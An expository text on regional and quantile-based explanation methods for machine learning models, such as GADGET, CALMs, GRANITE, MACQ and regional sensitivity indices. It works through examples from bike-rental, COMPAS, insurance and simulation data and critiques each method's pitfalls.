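The analysis of the bike data used a random forest with ten features, and it used ALE because features such as temperature and season are correlated. A single split by working day removed 88% of the heterogeneity in the effects of hour and working day. When temperature was added to both the features of interest and the features available for splitting, GADGET also split the working days by temperature. This reduced the heterogeneity of the hour's effect by a further 15%, but that of temperature's effect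 by only 3%. An interaction can therefore appear to affect one feature more than the other in this kind of analysis, although Shapley values treat interactions as symmetric.

One of the ten features was the number of casual riders in the same hour, which is part of the total that the forest predicts. Including it may have made the weather look less important than it is, since a high casual count is already a sign of good weather.

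### Which features really interact

GADGET extends a method that Herbinger, Bischl and Casalicchio introduced in *REPID* (2022). REPID uses only partial dependence and explains one feature at a time, so the regions can differ between features. GADGET can produce a single set of regions for several features and also works with ALE and SHAP.

*REPID* simulates an outcome whose slope on $x_2$ is $-8$, plus 8 if $x_1$ is positive, plus 16 if $x_3$ is 0. The four possible slopes, 16, 8, 0 and $-8$, are equally common. Their average is 4, a slope that no row has. Splitting on $x_3$ removes 80% of the variance of the slopes, and then splitting on $x_1$ removes the rest.

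In a model fitted to real data, curves also differ because of noise, so GADGET nearly always finds something to split. Herbinger and colleagues added a permutation procedure called PINT to select the features worth including. PINT shuffles the outcome, refits the model and measures each feature's heterogeneity, and it typically repeats this 100 or 200 times. It keeps a feature if its heterogeneity in the original model exceeds 95% of the values from the shuffled data. In the bike data, PINT kept only hour and working day.

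They tested PINT on simulated data in which $x_1$ and $x_2$ interact, $x_3$ is a noisy copy of $x_2$, and $x_4$ is irrelevant:

$$y = x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - 2x_1x_2.$$

In 30 repetitions at each sample size (300 and 500 rows), PINT never kept $x_3$ or $x_4$ and almost always kept $x_1$ and $x_2$. Without PINT, GADGET also split on $x_3$ and sometimes on $x_4$. Adding PINT left the reduction in heterogeneity about the same and often gave slightly fewer regions.

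When no feature had any influence on the outcome, each one passed in about 5% of 1,000 simulations, as it should. But shuffling the outcome destroys all effects, not only interactions, so the comparison is with data in which no feature has any effect. The researchers therefore call PINT a detection procedure, not a formal statistical test.

They also constructed a case in which PINT fails. The outcome depends on $x_1 \exp(x_2)$, and $x_3$ is almost equal to $\exp(x_2)$. The product $x_1x_3$ is easier for the model to learn, so PINT keeps $x_3$ far too often. PINT correctly detects an interaction in the model, but that interaction is not the one that generated the data.

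### Regions that come from impossible rows

When features are correlated, the impossible rows used to compute ICE curves and partial dependence can also produce false regions. Herbinger and colleagues studied this with a version of the cancelling model in which the slope on $x_1$ is 3 when $x_3$ is positive and $-3$ otherwise. They drew 1,000 rows, trained a neural network, and repeated this 30 times at each of four levels of correlation between $x_1$ and $x_3$.

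Up to a correlation of 0.7, all three versions of GADGET made their first split on $x_3$ every time. At 0.9, the ALE version still did so every time, the SHAP version in 97% of repetitions, and the partial dependence version in only 70%, splitting on $x_1$ in the rest. The network's test error was lower at a correlation of 0.9 than at 0, so good predictive accuracy did not prevent wrong splits. With an additive model that already contained the correct interaction, the partial dependence version chose the wrong feature only once in 30 repetitions. The neural network probably behaved more erratically where it had no data.

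Gkolemis and colleagues made the correlation perfect by setting $x_3$ equal to $x_1$. The effect of $x_1$ is then the same V shape, $3|x_1|$, in every row of the data. Partial dependence still produces two regions with opposite slopes, because it also evaluates the model at points where $x_1$ is positive and $x_3$ is negative, which never occur in the data. Their own method, a regional version of RHALE, uses slopes at the real data points and finds the V shape and no regions.

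SHAP also has trouble with interactions among many features, because it credits each feature with only half of a two-way interaction, as in the cancelling model, and with an even smaller share of an interaction among three or four features. Herbinger and colleagues simulated data with a hierarchy of such interactions and five correct regions. With boosted trees, GADGET found the second level of splits in about 90% of repetitions using partial dependence, ALE, or SHAP values recalculated after each split. Without recalculating the SHAP values, it found that level in only 10%. ALE tended to split too much, producing a median of seven regions instead of five.

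### A gap in recidivism scores that the average dilutes

COMPAS is a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending. Herbinger and colleagues trained a model on data from the news organisation ProPublica to predict whether defendants had a high or low risk score for violent crime. They included 3,373 African-American and Caucasian defendants and five features: age, number of prior crimes, severity of the charge, ethnicity and gender.

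On average, the model predicted a slightly higher risk for African-American than for Caucasian defendants, and for women than for men. GADGET split the data into four regions, first at an age of about 32 and then by the number of prior crimes, which removed 86% of the heterogeneity. The ethnicity and gender gaps were small among older defendants with few prior crimes and younger defendants with many, but larger among older defendants with many prior crimes and younger defendants with few. The averages therefore partly hide the gaps in the last two regions.

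The researchers suggest that the model may have learned a bias that affects some defendants more than others. The pattern could also come from measuring effects in percentage points. Suppose ethnicity adds 0.5 to the log-odds of a high score for everyone. This adds 12 percentage points at a predicted risk of 50%, but only 3 at 5% and 2 at 95%. Older defendants with few prior crimes have a low predicted risk, and younger defendants with many probably have a high one. Even a uniform effect on the log-odds would therefore produce smaller gaps in these two regions than in the others.

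A gap of 12 points would be just as serious for the defendants concerned if this explanation were correct, but the gap would not show that the model treats ethnicity differently in their region. Repeating the analysis with log-odds would help to tell the two explanations apart. Herbinger and colleagues note that their results describe a model trained on COMPAS scores, not COMPAS itself.

### Scoring the explanation and building regions into the model

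GADGET reports how much heterogeneity its splits remove, but an analyst may also want to know how well the regional curves reproduce the model. The Python package effector calculates this. Gkolemis, Diou and colleagues (2024), in *Effector*, describe the package, and their revised text from 2026 covers three scores:

- **Importance** is the spread of a feature's average curve.
- **Heterogeneity** is the typical distance of individual curves from that average.
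- **Explained variance** is the share of the variance in the model's predictions that the curves reproduce when added together.

In a neural network for the bike data, the hour has an importance of 122 rentals and a heterogeneity of 96 rentals, so individual effects vary around the average curve almost as much as the curve itself varies over the day. Splitting the data by working day, then by temperature on days off and by year on working days, lowers the heterogeneity to 55 rentals. One curve per feature explains 70.3% of the variance in the network's predictions. Adding regional curves for hour and temperature raises this to 90.2%.

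The package rejects splits that only repeat what other splits have captured. Splitting the effect of working day would add 5.5 percentage points of explained variance on its own, but it adds nothing once the effect of hour has separate curves for working days and days off, because both splits describe the same interaction.

Gkolemis and colleagues write that someone who studies these curves "understands 90.2% of the model's behavior". The curves do explain 90.2% of the variance over all rows, but they could still be badly wrong for a small group. The package requires each split to add at least one percentage point to this figure. If a group makes up 1% of the rows, correcting its curves can add that much only if the previous curves missed its predictions by about one standard deviation of the model's output.

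*Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) builds the regions into the predictive model itself. Its models, called CALMs, extend the generalised additive model (GAM), which adds up one curve per feature. A CALM can have several curves per feature, each for a different region. To fit one, the researchers train boosted trees, use GADGET's measure of heterogeneity to find regions for each feature, discard redundant splits and then fit the curves to the data.

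In the bike data, the CALM's curve for the hour adds 246 rentals at 8 am on working days and subtracts 122 on days off. The CALM splits the effect of temperature by hour instead, and keeps a single curve for humidity. Applying one set of regions to all features, as GADGET does, would split the humidity curve for no reason.

Across 24 datasets, CALMs were more accurate than a boosted GAM on 11 and about equally accurate on the other 13. Compared with a model that also includes surfaces for pairs of features, they were more accurate on one dataset, about equally accurate on 12 and less accurate on 11. The abstract describes CALMs and this second model as "broadly comparable" in accuracy, which overstates CALMs' results for regression, where they were less accurate on 8 of 14 datasets. CALMs may be easier to read, however. In a study with 25 participants, people answered 54% of questions correctly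 from CALM plots and 34% from plots with pairwise surfaces, although the researchers did not counterbalance the order.

### Regions where explanation methods agree

Explanation methods often contradict one another, and *GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) looks for regions where they agree. In one example, the model contains the term $3x_1x_2$ with $x_2 = \pm 1$. The effects of $x_1$ cancel on average, so partial dependence is flat while the ICE curves have slopes of 3 and $-3$. Among rows with $x_2 = 1$, both methods give a slope of 3. GRANITE takes any two such methods and searches for splits that reduce the difference between them. For ICE and partial dependence, this is also REPID's goal.

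The table shows how much disagreement remained in boosted trees trained on the bike data. The researchers found the regions on training data, measured the disagreement on test data, and averaged it over five runs.

| Methods compared | One level of splits | Two levels | Three levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICE and partial dependence | 30% | 12% | 4% |
| Permutation importance with and without interactions | 42% | 16% | 6% |
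| Ordinary and conditional permutation importance | 26% | 6% | 3% |

Neural networks and random forests gave similar results. The disagreement between methods also fell on test data, so the splits did not merely fit noise in the training rows. But three levels of splits can produce eight regions, and small regions bring methods into agreement anyway, because almost any smooth model is close to a sum of straight lines within a small enough part of the data.

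Feature importance also differs between the regions. After the early morning, temperature matters more than the year on days off but less than the year on working days. No feature matters much in the early morning. The working-day feature contributes only through interactions, so its global rank depends on whether the importance measure includes them.

The last row of the table concerns correlated features. Conditional permutation importance shuffles a feature while preserving its relationship with the others. An earlier method by Molnar and colleagues does this by finding subgroups in which the feature hardly depends on the other features, and shuffling only within them. If the subgroups were seasons, for instance, shuffling could not give a January night a July temperature. Such subgroups make the importance score more realistic, but the effect of temperature on rentals does not necessarily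 differ between them.

### Searching for the most unusual group

GADGET and GRANITE assign every row to a region. *Feature Importance Disparities for Data Bias Investigations* (Chang, Fishman and Neel, 2023) instead searches a very large collection of subgroups for one in which a feature's importance differs most from its importance in the whole dataset. The paper applies this search to four datasets with four importance methods and finds subgroups with large disparities. These subgroups also had potentially serious bias problems according to standard fairness metrics.

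The two approaches can lead to different groups. Suppose feature $a$ has a slope of 10 in 5% of the rows and 0 elsewhere, and feature $b$ has a slope of 3 in half the rows and $-3$ in the other half. The variance of the slopes is 4.75 for $a$ and 9 for $b$, so if both features have the same spread, GADGET will split the rows by the effect of $b$ first. A search based on mean absolute slopes would select the 5% of rows where the importance of $a$ is 10, compared with 0.5 overall. It would find no disparity for $b$, whose absolute slope is 3 everywhere, and would miss the change in sign.

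Searching is better suited to an audit, where one badly treated small group is reason enough to investigate. But the largest of many estimated differences is probably partly due to chance, so it needs checking on new data.

Another option is to score each row and leave the grouping until later. Bladen, Cutler and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Local Importance by Quantile Expectations*, propose a score called CLIQUE. For each row, they use a model trained without that row, replace one feature with each of 25 values spread over its range, and calculate how much the prediction error rises on average:

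$$V_{ij} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} L\bigl(y_i, f(v_m, x_{-j}^{(i)})\bigr) - L\bigl(y_i, f(x^{(i)})\bigr).$$

Here $v_1, \dots, v_M$ are the replacement values. If changing the feature never changes a row's prediction, the score is exactly 0. In one simulation, where $v_1$ and $v_2$ instead denote features, the outcome is 1 only when both exceed $-1/3$, so $v_1$ makes no difference when $v_2$ is below $-1/3$. In that region, the scores for $v_1$ had a mean absolute value of 0.009 for CLIQUE and 0.232 for SHAP, after the researchers scaled each method's largest value to 1.

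Revealing $v_1$ before $v_2$ changes the expected prediction, so SHAP's non-zero values are not errors. Bladen and colleagues say the comparison covers only this property and is not a general ranking of the methods.

The researchers also applied CLIQUE to 1,030 concrete samples. Cement content was on average 1.68 times as important for samples up to 75 days old as for older ones. With SHAP, the ratio was 1.36. They chose the 75-day threshold themselves after seeing that the average curve for age flattens between 50 and 100 days.

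A ratio like this can arise without an interaction. If the model is $f = x$, with $x$ spread evenly between $-1$ and 1, and predicts perfectly, the CLIQUE score under absolute error is $(1 + x^2)/2$. A row at either end of the range gets twice the score of a row in the middle, although the effect of $x$ is the same everywhere. Wagner found the same problem when splitting permutation importance by row. If the younger concrete samples had more extreme cement contents, that would explain some of the difference between the age groups.

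### Do the same splits come back?

Before treating a region as a real group, an analyst should at least check that it reappears when the model is trained on slightly different data. The CALM paper tests this by refitting its models on five cross-validation folds and on 20 bootstrap samples, drawn with replacement from the original rows. It then compares the splits for all 376 features in the 24 datasets.

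The decision whether to split a feature's effect was the same in all five folds for 77% of the features, and in at least four folds for 90%. The complete set of splitting features was the same in all five folds for 71% and in at least four for 81%. With bootstrap samples, these shares were one to three percentage points lower. Thresholds were also fairly stable, with a median spread of 0.08 standard deviations among the 88 splitting rules that appeared in at least three folds.

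These figures probably make the splits look more stable than they are. Models count as agreeing on a feature when they all leave it unsplit, and the method never splits features whose heterogeneity is below the median for their dataset. CALMs add about eight curves per dataset, while the datasets have almost 16 features on average, so at least half of the features usually keep a single curve. Much of the agreement may come from features that no model splits. The threshold figure covers only rules that recurred, and any two of the cross-validation training sets share three quarters of their rows. A more informative measure would be how often a split found by one model reappears in the others.

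In the bike data, GADGET with a random forest, effector with a neural network, GRANITE with boosted trees and the CALM all separate working days from days off when they explain the effect of the hour. Within those groups, GADGET splits working days by temperature, whereas effector splits them by year and uses temperature only for days off. These two analyses also use different features and effect methods, so the choice of model may not explain the difference.

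On the COMPAS data, Herbinger and colleagues kept the same model but switched from partial dependence to SHAP. The first split was again on age and the second on prior crimes, but the threshold for prior crimes moved from 4.5 to 2.5. The change of method alone would therefore put a defendant with three or four prior crimes in a different region.

Even a stable split can be arbitrary. In the model $f = x_1x_2$, with both features spread evenly between $-1$ and 1, the slope on $x_1$ is $x_2$. Splitting at $x_2 = 0$ removes 75% of the heterogeneity and gives regional curves with slopes of $-0.5$ and $0.5$. With enough data, the split would appear at 0 every time. Yet it separates rows with $x_2 = -0.01$ and $x_2 = 0.01$, which have almost the same slope, and groups rows with $x_2 = 0.01$ and $x_2 = 1$, which have very different slopes. In a similar simulation with a smooth interaction, a CALM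 explained 95.8% of the variance after dividing a feature into four ranges, although the formula contained no such ranges.

An analyst can check whether a threshold separates two distinct groups by plotting the slope, or the gap between groups, against the splitting feature without using the threshold. A jump at the threshold supports two groups, while a steady change means the threshold is only a convenient place to cut. Even if the boundary is real, the split can use the wrong feature, as when the model learned $x_1x_3$ instead of $x_1\exp(x_2)$. Refitting on more data of the same kind would repeat that mistake.

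"Working days" is a reasonable name for a group in the bike data. The category existed before the analysis, four different models separate it from days off, and commuting explains why the hour affects rentals differently. "Defendants over 32 with more than four prior crimes" has much less support as a group, because the second threshold depends on the explanation method and the gaps may partly reflect the percentage scale. Reporting it as a region of one model is safer, as is checking how the ethnicity gap changes with age and prior crimes before calling these defendants a distinct group.

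## Explaining predictions quantile by quantile in a model of casual cyclists

Regional effect methods group rows by their inputs, but one can also group them by the model's output and explain the low and high predictions separately. *Interpreting Deep Learning Models with Marginal Attribution by Conditioning on Quantiles* (Merz, Richman and colleagues, 2022; preprint 2021) does this with a method called MACQ. The paper applies MACQ to the Capital Bikeshare data, but with a different outcome, the share of rentals made by casual rather than registered users.

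### Value times slope

For a single row, MACQ multiplies the value of a feature by the model's slope at that row. Suppose an hour is 10 degrees warmer than a chosen reference point, and the predicted casual share rises by 0.8 percentage points per degree there. The attribution of temperature is then 8 points. MACQ averages these attributions over the rows whose prediction sits at quantile $u$:

$$A_j(u) = \mathbb{E}\left[x_j\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}\,\middle|\, f(x) = q_u\right].$$

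Here $q_u$ is the $u$-quantile of the model's predictions, not of the outcome, so 20% of the predictions lie below $q_{0.2}$. Plotting $A_j(u)$ against $u$ gives one curve per feature.

The formula comes from risk management. Banks and insurers often summarise the risk of a portfolio by its value-at-risk, which is a high quantile of its losses. To find out how much one risk factor contributes, an analyst can raise that factor by a small percentage in every scenario and see how far the quantile moves. If the factor goes up by a fraction $\varepsilon$, each loss changes by about $\varepsilon\, x_j\, \partial f/\partial x_j$. Only scenarios close to the quantile can cross it, so the quantile moves by the average change among those scenarios:

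$$\frac{d}{d\varepsilon}\, q_u\bigl(f(x_1, \dots, (1+\varepsilon)x_j, \dots, x_p)\bigr)\Big|_{\varepsilon=0} = A_j(u).$$

*Statistical Foundations of Actuarial Learning and its Applications* (Wüthrich and Merz, 2023) credits this identity to Hong and to Tsanakas and Millossovich, who proved it under different assumptions.

There is a second way to arrive at the formula, and it explains why the attributions roughly add up. Take the tangent to the model at a row and follow it back to the reference point, here 0. This gives $f(0) \approx f(x) - \sum_j x_j\, \partial f/\partial x_j$. Averaging over the rows at quantile $u$ and rearranging,

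$$q_u \approx f(0) + \sum_j A_j(u).$$

The attributions therefore divide the gap between the prediction at the reference point and the prediction at quantile $u$. The division is exact for a linear model.

For a curved model it can be badly wrong. Let $f = 1 - x^2$, and measure $x$ from a reference point at $-1$, where the prediction is 0. At the top of the hump the prediction is 1, but the slope is 0, so the attribution is 0 as well. MACQ corrects for this with second derivatives:

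$$B_{jk}(u) = \mathbb{E}\left[x_j x_k\,\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_j\,\partial x_k}\,\middle|\, f(x) = q_u\right], \qquad q_u \approx f(0) + \sum_j A_j(u) - \frac{1}{2}\sum_{j,k} B_{jk}(u).$$

At the top of the hump, $x$ is 1 unit from the reference point and the second derivative is $-2$, so the correction is $+1$, exactly the missing amount.

The terms with $j \ne k$ measure interactions. In the model $f = x_1x_2$, each feature has a first-order attribution of $q_u$, so the two attributions add up to twice the prediction, and the interaction terms subtract the surplus. One can plot the interaction terms separately or split each one equally between its two features. In this model, splitting them gives each feature half of the prediction.

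Both approximations depend on the reference point. Merz and colleagues choose it by gradient descent, minimising the squared gap between the true quantiles and their second-order approximation over a grid of quantile levels. All attributions are relative to that point, so, as Wüthrich and Merz warn, an attribution can be small because the slope is small or because the feature's value is near the reference.

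Hardly any row has a prediction exactly equal to $q_u$, so the averages have to be smoothed. One ranks the rows by their predictions, plots each row's attribution against its rank, and fits a local regression through the points. A wider bandwidth makes the averages less noisy but mixes rows with quite different predictions. With 17,379 hours of bike data, a window one percentage point wide would contain about 174 rows, and a window ten points wide about 1,738. Near the lowest and highest quantiles, most of the neighbouring rows are on one side.

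### Reading the curves for the casual share

In a network that predicts the share of casual cyclists, a feature that accounts only for the low predictions can be important at the low quantiles even if its global importance is small.

Equally accurate networks can rely on different features, and month and temperature are so closely related that a network can use one in place of the other. An analyst should therefore refit the network a few times and check that the curves keep their shape.

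Working day is awkward for MACQ because it is either 0 or 1, and the network's slope describes a small change that never happens. Suppose a network has learned a steep S-curve between the two values, $f = 1/(1 + e^{-10(x - 0.5)})$. Going from 0 to 1 raises the prediction by 0.99. But the curve is almost flat at both ends, so with a reference point of 0, value times slope at $x = 1$ is only 0.07. Wüthrich and Merz say the method suits continuous features best, and suggest first turning categories into continuous variables.

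MACQ curves change even in models where every effect is constant. If the curve for hour were higher at moderate casual shares than at low ones, hour might have a stronger effect there in the network, but the curve would be poor evidence of that.

### Constant effects with changing attributions

Take the linear model

$$\mu = X_1 + 2X_2,$$

where $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent standard normal features. One more unit of $X_1$ always adds 1, and one more unit of $X_2$ always adds 2. The output has variance $1 + 4 = 5$. Among rows with output $q_u$, the average of $X_1$ is $q_u/5$ and the average of $X_2$ is $2q_u/5$. Multiplying by the slopes gives

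$$A_1(u) = \frac{q_u}{5}, \qquad A_2(u) = \frac{4q_u}{5}.$$

| Quantile level $u$ | Prediction $q_u$ | Attribution of $X_1$ | Attribution of $X_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −2.87 | −0.57 | −2.29 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 2.87 | 0.57 | 2.29 |
| 99% | 5.20 | 1.04 | 4.16 |

Both attributions are 0 at the median and grow towards the extremes, although neither feature's effect changes. The attributions vary only because rows with high predictions tend to have high feature values. Selecting rows by their predictions also makes the average value of $X_2$ in those rows twice that of $X_1$. Since $X_2$ has twice the slope as well, its attribution is four times as large.

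At the median, both features' attributions average zero, but each feature's attributions have a standard deviation of 0.89 across individual rows. Within each row, the two attributions cancel exactly because the output is 0. Plotting individual attributions around the average curve, as Merz and colleagues also do, shows this spread.

A feature's attribution in this model also depends on the other feature's slope. At the 90% quantile, the attribution of $X_1$ would be 1.28 if the slope on $X_2$ were 0 instead of 2, and 0.13 if that slope were 10. The effect of $X_1$ is the same in all three models, but when $X_2$ causes more variation in the output, a high output is weaker evidence about the value of $X_1$.

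The reference point can change how the features rank. If we measure $X_2$ from 1 instead of 0, all its attributions fall by 2, and its attribution at the 90% quantile is 0.29, below the 0.57 of $X_1$. Searching for the best reference point does not help here, because the second-order approximation is exact for any linear or quadratic function at every reference point. In a linear model, differences in attribution between quantile levels are safer to interpret than the attributions themselves, since the differences do not depend on the reference point.

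$X_2$ always ranks first in the table, but even a change in the ranking would not be better evidence of a changing effect. Let $f = x_1 + x_2$, where $x_1$ is 10 in 5% of the rows and 0 in the others, and $x_2$ is standard normal and independent of $x_1$. At the 90% quantile, nearly all rows have $x_1 = 0$, and the attributions are 0 for $x_1$ and about 1.6 for $x_2$. At the 97.5% quantile, they are 10 and 0. The ranking reverses even though each feature has a slope of 1 in every row.

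Comparisons between quantile levels, like the gaps in the COMPAS scores, depend on whether the output is in percentages or log-odds. Switching from log-odds to percentages multiplies all first-order attributions at a given level by $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the predicted share. This leaves the ranking at that level unchanged, but the factor is more than four times as large at a share of 30% as at 5%.

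To find out whether a feature's effect changes, an analyst can average the slope alone, rather than value times slope, over the rows at each quantile. *Differential Quantile-Based Sensitivity in Discontinuous Models* (Pesenti, Millossovich and Tsanakas, 2023) interprets both averages in terms of risk, as the results of different ways of stressing an input. Raising the input by a percentage leads to value times slope, as in MACQ, while adding a fixed amount leads to the average slope. In $X_1 + 2X_2$, the average slopes are 1 and 2 at every quantile, which correctly shows that neither feature's effect changes.

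Like a rising α-curve, a changing average slope may come from curvature instead of an interaction. To tell curvature from an interaction, one has to compare rows with the same value of the feature.

### Independent features that trade off

Fixing the output also creates relationships between features. Suppose the predicted casual share is 10% in cold hours on working days, 20% if the hour is either warm or on a day off, but not both, and 30% if it is both. Suppose also that warm hours are equally common on working days and days off. Among the hours with a predicted share of 20%, every warm hour falls on a working day and every cold hour on a day off. Temperature and working day are therefore perfectly associated in this group, although they are unrelated in the full data. Statisticians call this collider bias, or Berkson's paradox.

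In the linear model, all rows with output $q$ satisfy $X_1 = q - 2X_2$, so the two features have a correlation of $-1$ among those rows, even though they are independent overall. The correlation is weaker in wider output bands, at $-0.94$ in the middle fifth of the predictions and $-0.56$ in the top fifth.

Selecting rows by output also distorts simple comparisons. Within the top fifth, a regression of the output on $X_1$ alone gives a slope of 0.26 instead of 1, because rows with a high $X_1$ can be in the band with a lower $X_2$. For $X_2$ alone, the slope is 1.17 instead of 2. A regression on both features gives the correct slopes of 1 and 2, but with real data, the regression would have to include every feature the model uses, in the right form. Selection also complicates variance-based profiles by output band, since inputs that are independent in the whole dataset are dependent within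 a band.

MACQ computes its slopes row by row from the full model, so this distortion does not affect them. But the selection determines which feature values the method averages. In the bike data, a low predicted share could come from cold weather, a working day or the time of year, and the attributions at the 20% quantile depend on how often each combination of these conditions occurs. A different mix of weather could change the attributions even if the network stayed the same.

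### Motor insurance and fair premiums

Wüthrich and Merz use MACQ on a network that predicts how often drivers make motor liability insurance claims. The network has three hidden layers with 20, 15 and 10 neurons, and the analysis uses the logarithm of the claim frequency. They choose the reference point using the quantiles from 1% to 99%. With the second-order terms, the attributions reproduce the quantiles of the predictions quite well, and interactions contribute most above the 80% level.

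The bonus-malus level, a score that goes up after claims and down in years without them, ranks first by a clear margin in permutation importance. It is also the most important feature under MACQ, which additionally shows contributions from the driver's age, fuel type, vehicle brand and region.

The plots of individual attributions show that small values are easy to misread. Drivers with a bonus-malus level of 70 to 80 have attributions near zero because the reference point lies in that range. Young drivers also have attributions near zero because the reference point is close to them, but this doesn't mean that age has no effect on their predicted claims. For fuel type, the chosen reference point was closer to diesel cars, so these had the smaller attributions, but the order changed in runs with other random seeds.

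The same plots also showed a suspicious record among the low predictions, a 20-year-old driver with only two days of insurance cover and a bonus-malus level of 68, which should not be possible at that age. Finding such a record requires no assumption about how effects differ between quantiles, so the counterexamples above do not weaken this use of the method.

Several researchers have since extended or reused these sensitivities. Multiplying an input's value by the model's slope doesn't work for trees, because their slope is 0 almost everywhere. Pesenti and colleagues derive a formula that uses the jumps in the output instead, and apply it to an insurer's portfolio exposed to reinsurers' defaults. Suppose a reinsurer defaults when some measure of its finances falls below a threshold, and the default adds a fixed loss to the portfolio. The sensitivity of value-at-risk then depends on how likely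 the reinsurer is to be right at the threshold, and on how often the extra loss would push the total past the quantile. The researchers also cover discrete inputs, and a version in which stressing one input changes the inputs that depend on it. That version treats statistical dependence as if the stressed input caused the others to change.

More recent work uses sensitivities to define fair prices. *Marginal Fairness* (Huang and Pesenti, 2025) modifies the pricing rule so that decisions based on risk measures are insensitive to small changes in the distribution of protected attributes such as gender, race and religion. *Discrimination-Insensitive Pricing* (Miao and Pesenti, 2026) keeps the rule and changes the probabilities instead. The insurer may use a protected feature $D$ to model losses, but sets the premium from the permitted features $x$. Miao and Pesenti look for the probabilities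 closest to the real ones under which the premium has zero sensitivity to $D$ and the expected loss for customers with features $x$ is unchanged.

Their sensitivity is again value times slope, but averaged over customers with the same permitted features and weighted according to the pricing rule. In one of their examples, the expected loss is $\beta_1 x + \beta_2 x D$ and the premium equals the expected loss, so the sensitivity is $\beta_2\, x\, \mathbb{E}[D \mid x]$.

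This definition has the same problem with the reference point. Suppose $D$ is gender, with women and men equally common at every $x$. If the insurer codes them as $-1$ and $1$, the average of $D$ is 0 and the premium already counts as insensitive to gender. If it codes them as 0 and 1 and rewrites the formula so that every customer's expected loss stays the same, the sensitivity becomes $\beta_2 x$, and no reweighting that keeps both groups in the portfolio can make it zero. Miao and Pesenti remark that the numbers assigned to categories are often arbitrary, but here they determine whether the same premium counts as insensitive to gender.

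## Sensitivity across output ranges in models of pallets, floods and steel

MACQ tracks how average attributions change from low predictions to high ones. Another way to compare output ranges is to rank the inputs in each range by their share of that range's variance. Kozlova, Helo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Global Importance*, condense such a comparison into one number, the heterogeneity index. They apply it to simulation models, in which engineers write the formulas themselves and run them thousands of times with randomly drawn inputs.

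Researchers have compared regions of a model's output since at least 1980, when Spear and Hornberger studied nutrient pollution in Peel Inlet, Australia. They sorted simulation runs into those that showed a behaviour of interest and those that did not, and compared the distribution of each input in the two groups. This is called regional sensitivity analysis. Raguet and Marrel (2018), in *Target and Conditional Sensitivity Analysis with Emphasis on Dependence Measures*, give the usual measure, which is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions:

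$$\sup_x \bigl|F_j(x \mid Y \in C) - F_j(x \mid Y \notin C)\bigr|,$$

where $C$ is the region of interest. Suppose 90% of simulated floods happen behind dykes lower than 3 m, but only 14% of the other runs have such low dykes. The gap for dyke height is then at least 0.76.

Later methods change how the regions are chosen or what is measured. Pappenberger, Iorgulescu and Beven (2006), in *Sensitivity analysis based on regional splits and regression trees (SARS-RT)*, use regression trees to find the regions. Wei, Lu and Song (2015), in *Regional and parametric sensitivity analysis of Sobol׳ indices*, study how Sobol indices change when the inputs become less uncertain. *Inverting Regional Sensitivity Analysis to reveal sensitive model behaviors* (2022) searches for the output region that a given input explains best. Helo, Kozlova and colleagues (2026), in *Regional Variance‐Based Sensitivity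 Analysis and a Study of Regional Equifinality*, compute shares of variance within each region, and the heterogeneity index summarises how much these shares differ.

### How to compute the index

The default procedure has five steps:

1. Sort the runs by the output, or by one of the inputs, and cut them into five regions with equally many runs.
2. In each region, compute an importance score for every input. These scores form the region's sensitivity profile.
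3. Divide the scores in each profile by their sum.
4. For each pair of regions, add up the absolute differences between the two profiles and halve the total.
5. Average the results over all ten pairs.

The score in step 2 is the first-order Sobol index plus half of each interaction with another input:

$$S_i^{\text{comb}} = S_i + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{j \ne i} S_{ij}, \qquad S_{ij} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_i, X_j])}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)} - S_i - S_j.$$

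The index runs from 0, when all regions have the same profile, to 1. With only two regions, an index of 0.6 means that turning one profile into the other requires moving 60% of the importance from some inputs to others. Defining the regions by the output gives the model's output index, and defining them by an input gives that input's index.

One of the test models is simple enough to work through by hand:

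$$Y = A + (1 + 4K)B,$$

where $A$ and $B$ are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and $K$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. When $K = 0$, the model is $A + B$ and each input contributes half of the variance. When $K = 1$, it is $A + 5B$. Multiplying an input by 5 multiplies its variance by 25, so the shares are 1/26 and 25/26. $K$ is constant within each region and drops out of the profiles. Its index is

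$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\left|\frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{26}\right| + \left|\frac{1}{2} - \frac{25}{26}\right|\right) = \frac{6}{13} \approx 0.46.$$

Over all runs, the scores are 0.04 for $A$, 0.42 for $B$ and 0.54 for $K$. An analyst who saw only these scores would probably ignore $A$, although it accounts for half of the variance in half of the runs. But the slope on $A$ is 1 in every run. $A$'s share of the variance falls from 1/2 to 1/26 only because $B$ varies more when $K = 1$. The index therefore measures changes in an input's relative importance, which can change while the input's effect stays the same.

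A positive index, like a rising α-curve, can come from curvature as well as from interactions. The benchmark function $10x_1 + 0.5x_2^3$, with both inputs between $-5$ and 5, has no interactions. The index of $x_1$ is 0 because its linear term varies equally in every fifth of the input's range. The cubic term varies much more at the ends of the range than in the middle, so the index of $x_2$ is about 0.11.

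### Scores that shift in an additive model

*Simple binning algorithm and SimDec visualization for comprehensive sensitivity analysis* (Kozlova, Ahola and colleagues, 2023) explains how to estimate the scores from any table of runs. To find $S_i$, the method cuts the input's range into bins, averages the output in each bin, and divides the variance of these averages by the variance of the output. For a pair of inputs, it averages the output in each cell of a grid, using far fewer intervals per input so that each cell still contains enough runs. With ten bins for a single input, for example, the grid is three by three.

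Helo and colleagues used this method on $Y = A + B$, with both inputs spread evenly between 1 and 10. They ran the model 10,000 times and divided the output into ten bands. In the middle bands, the scores added up to much less than 1. The researchers explain that a middling output can come from a low $A$ and a high $B$ or the reverse, so knowing only one input doesn't help much in predicting the output. They call this loss of explained variance regional equifinality. Restricting the output to one band also makes the inputs dependent, as with the casual cyclists. The correlation between $A$ and $B$ was about $-0.5$ in the outermost bands and nearly $-1$ in the middle.

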